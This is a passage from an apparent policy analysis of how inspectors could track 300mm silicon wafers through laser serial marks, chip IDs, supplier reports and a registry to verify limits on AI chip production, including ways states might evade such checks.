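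The reporting duty would still make this harder. Because the supplier has reported the delivery, the fab can't claim that the wafers never arrived. It has to account for them by overstating its wafer starts, scrap, stocks or use of test wafers, all of which inspectors can check on site. The supplier's report is therefore most useful where inspectors can also enter the fab.

A declared fab could also use the extra wafers itself and under-report its chip output. Qualification records would be even less help here, because the fab would already have approved the wafer for that process. Inspectors would need to count wafers entering the production line or finished wafers leaving it.

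### Brokers and small buyers

A broker could conceal the final user by buying from a wafer maker and reselling to a secret fab. The first sale might look normal, since wafer makers already sell to traders and some small customers have no direct account with a wafer maker. Brokers can also collect wafers from fabs that ordered too many. An agreement could require every reseller to register and report each sale until the wafers reached a declared user.

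Small buyers would be a weak point. Universities, toolmakers and research institutes all use 300mm wafers, and inspectors could not visit them all every month. If 100 such buyers each diverted only 260 wafers a year, or 10 to 11 boxes, together they would supply enough for a million H100-size dies. Coordinating 100 organisations would be risky for the violator, but a few large toolmakers could supply the same number of wafers with fewer people involved.

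An exemption for small orders would let a broker avoid the count by splitting a large purchase into many small ones. The agreement could simplify the paperwork for a laboratory that buys one box, but it should still count the box.

### Copying an approved process

A hidden fab might not need to qualify its wafers with a supplier if it had the same machines and recipes as a declared fab, because it could use the wafer that the declared fab had already approved. Commercial chipmakers sometimes copy a process from one fab to another in great detail to avoid repeating development work. The hidden fab's engineers would still have to adjust their machines and run trial lots, but the wafer maker might not hear about it.

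A secret fab could therefore take less than the one to two years that 沪硅产业 gives for approval. Much of that time goes on protecting commercial yields and satisfying customers, which would matter less to a government. A government could shorten the reliability tests and replace chips that failed early, or complete the tests in a declared fab before the agreement began.

The copying would be hardest to detect if the declared fab also bought the wafers. The supplier would have no new customer, address or specification to report. Inspectors would have to catch the wafers leaving the declared fab, or find some of them at the hidden one and prove where they came from.

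## Laser marks on individual wafers

Most 300mm wafers already have a serial number, because fabs need to tell thousands of otherwise identical wafers apart. The wafer maker engraves it with a laser, and the fab's machines read it during production. An agreement could use these marks to follow individual wafers instead of only comparing totals, and inspectors who found a stray wafer could trace it more easily.

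### What the marks contain

The marks follow SEMI standards. SEMI's general standard for polished wafers, M1, has a part for 300mm wafers, M1.15. According to *SEMI Wafer Marking Specifications*, an appendix to the manual for a wafer reader, M1.15 combines a machine-readable code with a line of 12 letters and digits that people can also read, both on the back of the wafer. M1.15 also fixes their position relative to the notch in the wafer's edge, according to Barcodesoft's *Wafer Marking Studio*.

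SEMI's standard T7 defines the machine code as a data matrix, a grid of dots that works much like a QR code. Barcodesoft's *SEMI T7 Data Matrix Back Surface Marking* gives its size as 8 by 32 cells in a space of 1 by 4 mm. The code holds twelve characters. The supplier assigns eight to the wafer, two identify the supplier, and the last two are check characters that software calculates from the other ten. If a machine misreads the code, the check characters usually won't match the rest. Barcodesoft follows a 2002 edition of T7, but a 2021 TSMC patent by Peng, Huang and colleagues, *Methods for selectively forming identification mark on semiconductor wafer*, still describes a grid of the same dimensions.

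The line of characters can repeat the message in the grid. The line is optional according to the manual, but Cognex, which makes wafer readers, claims that every 300mm wafer has both marks (Cognex, 2011). Cognex's readers scan the grid first and use the characters if processing has damaged the grid.

Twelve characters leave little room to describe the wafer. Peng and colleagues write that the grid can specify the wafer's doping type, resistivity, source crystal and number within that crystal. A reader must presumably look up most of this in the supplier's records. M12, SEMI's standard for 12-character marks, works this way and links each wafer to properties stored in a database. An 18-character standard, M13, puts the origin, approximate resistivity, dopant and crystal orientation in the mark itself, according to SEMI, but the manual lists it only for wafers up to 200 mm. Nguyen reported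 in 2020, in *Major Revision to Specification for Alphanumeric Marking of Silicon Wafers*, that SEMI planned to merge M12 into M13 because the standards were confusing suppliers and buyers. SEMI still lists both as current, with revisions from 2023.

SEMI's standards are not laws, so whether a wafer needs a mark depends mainly on what the buyer and supplier agree. Wafer World describes leaving wafers unmarked as a risky shortcut rather than an offence. An agreement to limit chip production would have to require at least one of the marks on every 300mm wafer, including test wafers.

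### When the wafer gets its mark

Wafer makers can engrave the mark after slicing the crystal but before etching and polishing, which smooth away the raised rim the laser leaves around each dot. *Method of producing laser-marked silicon wafer and laser-marked silicon wafer* (2022), a patent, describes a 300mm wafer on which 14 laser pulses make each dot. The finished dots are about 58 micrometres deep.

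Some wafers fail polishing after they are marked and never leave the plant. At 中欣晶圆, about 6% failed at that stage in 2022. At that failure rate, a plant that ships 2.4 million wafers a year would also produce about 150,000 marked rejects. If inspectors recorded serial numbers only at shipment, the plant could report good wafers as rejects and sell them secretly. Inspectors should instead record each number when the laser engraves it.

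### Following one wafer to the chip

The supplier packs finished wafers into boxes, and a separate SEMI standard, T3, covers the box labels. Inspectors can't trust the label alone, but to read the marks on the wafers they have to lift them at least partly out of the box. The expired patent *Semiconductor wafer edge marking* proposes putting a code on the wafer's rim so that a machine could read it while the wafers stay in their carrier.

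At the fab, software assigns the wafer to a lot. Peng and colleagues describe machines that read the supplier's code from the back of the wafer as they build each layer. *Vision system tracks wafer processes*, in Vision Systems Design, describes an ion implanter (a machine that shoots dopants into the silicon) that reads the mark and sends the data to a central computer. A modern fab should therefore already have a record of which blank entered which production line, at least for its product wafers.

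The back marks disappear when a packaging company grinds the wafer thinner. In the process that Peng and colleagues describe, the fab first engraves another mark on the front, in the protective layer above the finished circuits. Its number usually differs from the supplier's, and the fab's database links the two. Inspectors would need that database to trace a thinned wafer to the company that made the blank. A mark on the upper part of the rim would survive grinding, according to the edge-marking patent, although films deposited during production might make it harder to read.

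The front mark is outside the area that carries dies, so sawing the wafer into dies separates the chips from it. After that, the electronic chip ID identifies each chip. The blogger nacicankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that fabs store this ID in tiny fuses while testing the dies, before packaging. It typically records the lot, the wafer's number and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package.

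Bonded chips start as two blank wafers, each with its own serial number. If a memory fab had to report both serial numbers, inspectors would no longer have to guess whether its 100,000 finished wafers used 100,000 blanks or 200,000.

A reclaimed wafer may keep its original mark for years. If the reclaimer removes equal amounts from both sides, a wafer thinned by 100 micrometres loses 50 micrometres from its back, so a mark 58 micrometres deep would then be only 8 micrometres deep. A 2026 patent application, *Silicon Wafer with Laser Mark and Manufacturing Method of the Same*, describes dots 80 to 110 micrometres deep, which would last longer. Pure Wafer offers to engrave new marks on reclaimed wafers. The reclaimer would then have to report the old and new numbers together, or one wafer would appear in the records as two.

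### Whether TSMC has a record of every chip

nacicankaya argues that TSMC very probably has a record of every AI chip it has made, with an ID for each. This is an inference. The chip-ID standard is more than ten years old, and TSMC needs such records to track yields and manufacturing faults. The patent by Peng and colleagues offers some support, since it describes TSMC's wafer marks and a database linking them. But patents describe what a company might do, and this one covers wafers, not individual chips.

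If the record exists, it could help settle how many Ascend dies Huawei obtained from TSMC, a number on which outside estimates differ widely. TSMC would first have to identify which orders came from firms buying for Huawei.

nacicankaya wants TSMC to protect the record now, before anyone has a reason to alter it, with the same kind of digital fingerprint that a supplier could use for its ledger. Software would calculate a fingerprint of each entry, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one was left, which TSMC could publish without revealing the entries. The method also works well for large registries. With 48 million entries, roughly the number of new wafers China's fabs would buy in a year at full capacity, a company could prove that one wafer was on the list by showing inspectors only 26 of the intermediate fingerprints.

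As with a supplier's ledger, the fingerprint can't show whether the original entries were true. nacicankaya finds it contrived to suppose that TSMC left chips out from the start, because the company would have had to hide them before governments wanted secret production. The worry is much more realistic for a fab that answers to the state under inspection.

### How a wafer registry could work

A registry would extend the suppliers' monthly reports from boxes to individual wafers. The wafer maker would log each serial number at marking, then report either that the wafer failed inspection or which box it shipped in. The fab would scan the wafers on arrival and later report whether each one entered a production line, became a test wafer, broke or went to a reclaimer. For wafers that became chips, the fab would also report its own lot and wafer numbers, so that inspectors could trace a chip ID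 back to the original blank wafer.

The amount of data would be small. Even with ten entries of 100 bytes for each wafer, China's 48 million new wafers a year would take up about 48 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Scanning test wafers would be more work, since fabs have often moved them by hand.

Tracking individual wafers improves on comparing totals mainly because errors no longer cancel out. Suppose a fab fails to report one wafer's arrival and wrongly reports another as scrapped. The totals may still agree, but the registry shows two wafers with incomplete or false histories. Inspectors can ask to see a particular wafer instead of asking why a total is off by a few thousand.

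Wafers made before the agreement would need to go into the registry too. Most should already have marks, because SEMI first published T7 in 1997. If suppliers still have their old shipping records, inspectors could compare the wafer numbers in them with the ones a state declares, and ask about any that are missing. A fab could truthfully answer that it used many of them years ago, so this check would work best for recent deliveries.

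Parts of the chip industry want similar records for other reasons. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) summarises a talk by Prabhu Jayanna of the chip designer AMD, who called for a digital record from raw wafer to finished device, with cryptographic protection and outside audits, to stop counterfeiting and tampering. His plan would not limit production, but companies that built it would already have much of what a registry needs.

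### How many wafers to check

Inspectors would test the registry by picking wafers inside a fab and looking up their numbers. The formula for checking boxes works for single wafers too. If 1% of the wafers are unregistered, inspectors need to check 299 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The table gives the figures for a Chinese fab of average size, which starts 550,000 wafers a year.

| Unregistered share | Unregistered wafers a year | H100-size dies at 60% yield | Wafers to check |
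|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27,500 | 1 million | 59 |
| 1% | 5,500 | 210,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 550 | 21,000 | 2,995 |

If all 299 wafers checked were registered, it would be unlikely that 1% or more of the fab's wafers were unregistered, but the fab could still have a few unregistered ones.

The wafers also have to come from different lots, because a fab would probably keep unregistered wafers together. Twelve full lots of 25 contain 300 wafers, but if 1% of the lots were unregistered, the chance of picking at least one of them would be only 11%. Inspectors should therefore take one wafer from each of 299 lots, or they could scan whole lots by machine. HTT's *New WaferReaderDivision Brochure is out!* advertises a reader that decodes 25 marks within a minute. It is for 200mm wafers, but a 300mm version at that speed could read 299 lots in about five hours.

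Honest mistakes would cause some mismatches. If one registered wafer in a thousand had a clerical error, a sample of 299 wafers would have a 26% chance of including at least one, so inspectors would need to investigate each mismatch before accusing anyone. Unreadable marks should be rarer. *Laser marking micro ID for wafer identification* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) reports an average read rate of 100% for codes slightly smaller than those in T7, though marks may be harder to read after a wafer has been through a fab.

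### Removed, invented and copied marks

Removing a mark would not help a declared fab much, since an unmarked wafer would itself break the rules. Removal would also leave evidence, because grinding 58 micrometres off the back of a new wafer would reduce its thickness from 775 to 717 micrometres, and new wafers normally vary by only about 20 micrometres. A secret fab might still remove marks so that nobody could trace its supplier if inspectors found the wafers.

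Engraving a false mark is easy. SVM's *Wafer Laser Marking Services* advertises SEMI-standard marks on wafers of up to 300 mm, comparable in quality to those of the big wafer makers. The check characters, which catch misreadings, don't prevent forgery, because Barcodesoft's software adds them automatically.

Inspectors could catch an invented number by looking it up in the registry, but a number copied from a registered wafer would pass. Random sampling would rarely find copies, because the sample would have to include both a copy and its original. If the average-sized fab used 5,500 copies in a year and the originals also passed through it, a sample of 299 wafers would have about a 0.2% chance of including a matching pair.

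The registry would catch copies much more reliably if the fab's machines automatically submitted every number they read. Any number that entered production twice would then raise an alarm. A forger would prefer to copy numbers from wafers that no machine would read again, such as broken ones, so the registry should also reject the number of any wafer already reported broken or otherwise out of production. But a fab that controls its own machines could block the second reading. Inspectors would therefore need their own reader where wafers enter the production line, and a camera or counter to show that no wafer bypassed it.

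### False scrap reports

A fab could also report a good wafer as broken and then use it. To supply a million H100-size dies this way, an average-sized fab would have to write off an extra 26,000 wafers a year, nearly 5% of the wafers it starts. Those losses might look suspicious at one fab, but not if they were spread across ten.

Inspectors could require fabs to keep scrapped wafers until someone had checked them. If a fab had already used 5% of the wafers it reported as scrap, inspectors who asked to see 59 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They would need to see each whole wafer, or enough pieces to make one, because the fab could engrave a missing wafer's serial number on a fragment of another.

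The same rule should apply to wafer makers. If a 中欣晶圆 plant making 2.4 million wafers a year reported an 8% reject rate when the true rate was 6%, it could divert about 50,000 wafers a year, enough for nearly two million H100-size dies at 60% yield.

### Wafers from an undeclared plant

An undeclared plant could supply unmarked wafers. Sampling at a declared fab would probably reveal them, unless the plant had instead marked them with copied valid numbers. If the wafers went to an undeclared fab, inspectors would never see them, and even a perfect registry would show nothing wrong.

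Finished chips might still reveal a secret fab. Inspectors at a data centre could read some chip IDs and ask which registered wafers the chips came from. A missing ID, or one with an unknown lot number, would need explaining. nacicankaya points out that someone tampering with a finished chip can blow more fuses but can't restore blown ones, so it would be difficult to change one valid ID into another. But a secret fab would program its own fuses, so it could copy the IDs of declared chips from the start. If two chips had IDs giving the same position on the same wafer, one ID would have to be false, but inspectors would need to read both chips to discover this.

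### Physical features that are harder to copy

A natural fingerprint would be better than a number that anyone can engrave, but no published research seems to have shown that inspectors could identify a blank wafer by its physical features and recognise it again after a fab had processed it. Doping and oxygen content would not be enough to tell wafers apart, since neighbouring slices of one crystal are nearly identical in both.

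Inspectors may learn more from the laser dots themselves. *Method of Printing Laser Mark and Method of Producing Laser-Marked Silicon Wafer* reports that some strain remains in the silicon around the dots even after etching. The 2022 patent describes dots that are wide at the top and narrower below, so their shape may indicate how the maker used its laser. Inspectors could compare a suspicious mark with genuine ones from the same supplier, though a match would point to a type of laser process, not a particular wafer.

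The dots might also reveal that someone added the mark late. *Influence of Laser Marking on Silicon Wafer Properties* (1983) found that marks that weren't etched afterward caused nearby crystal defects after the wafer was oxidized, and that dots could leave slag above the polished surface. Etching after marking prevented the defects, so a careful forger could avoid them. A hidden wafer plant could avoid them without an extra step by engraving its false numbers at the normal stage, before etching and polishing.
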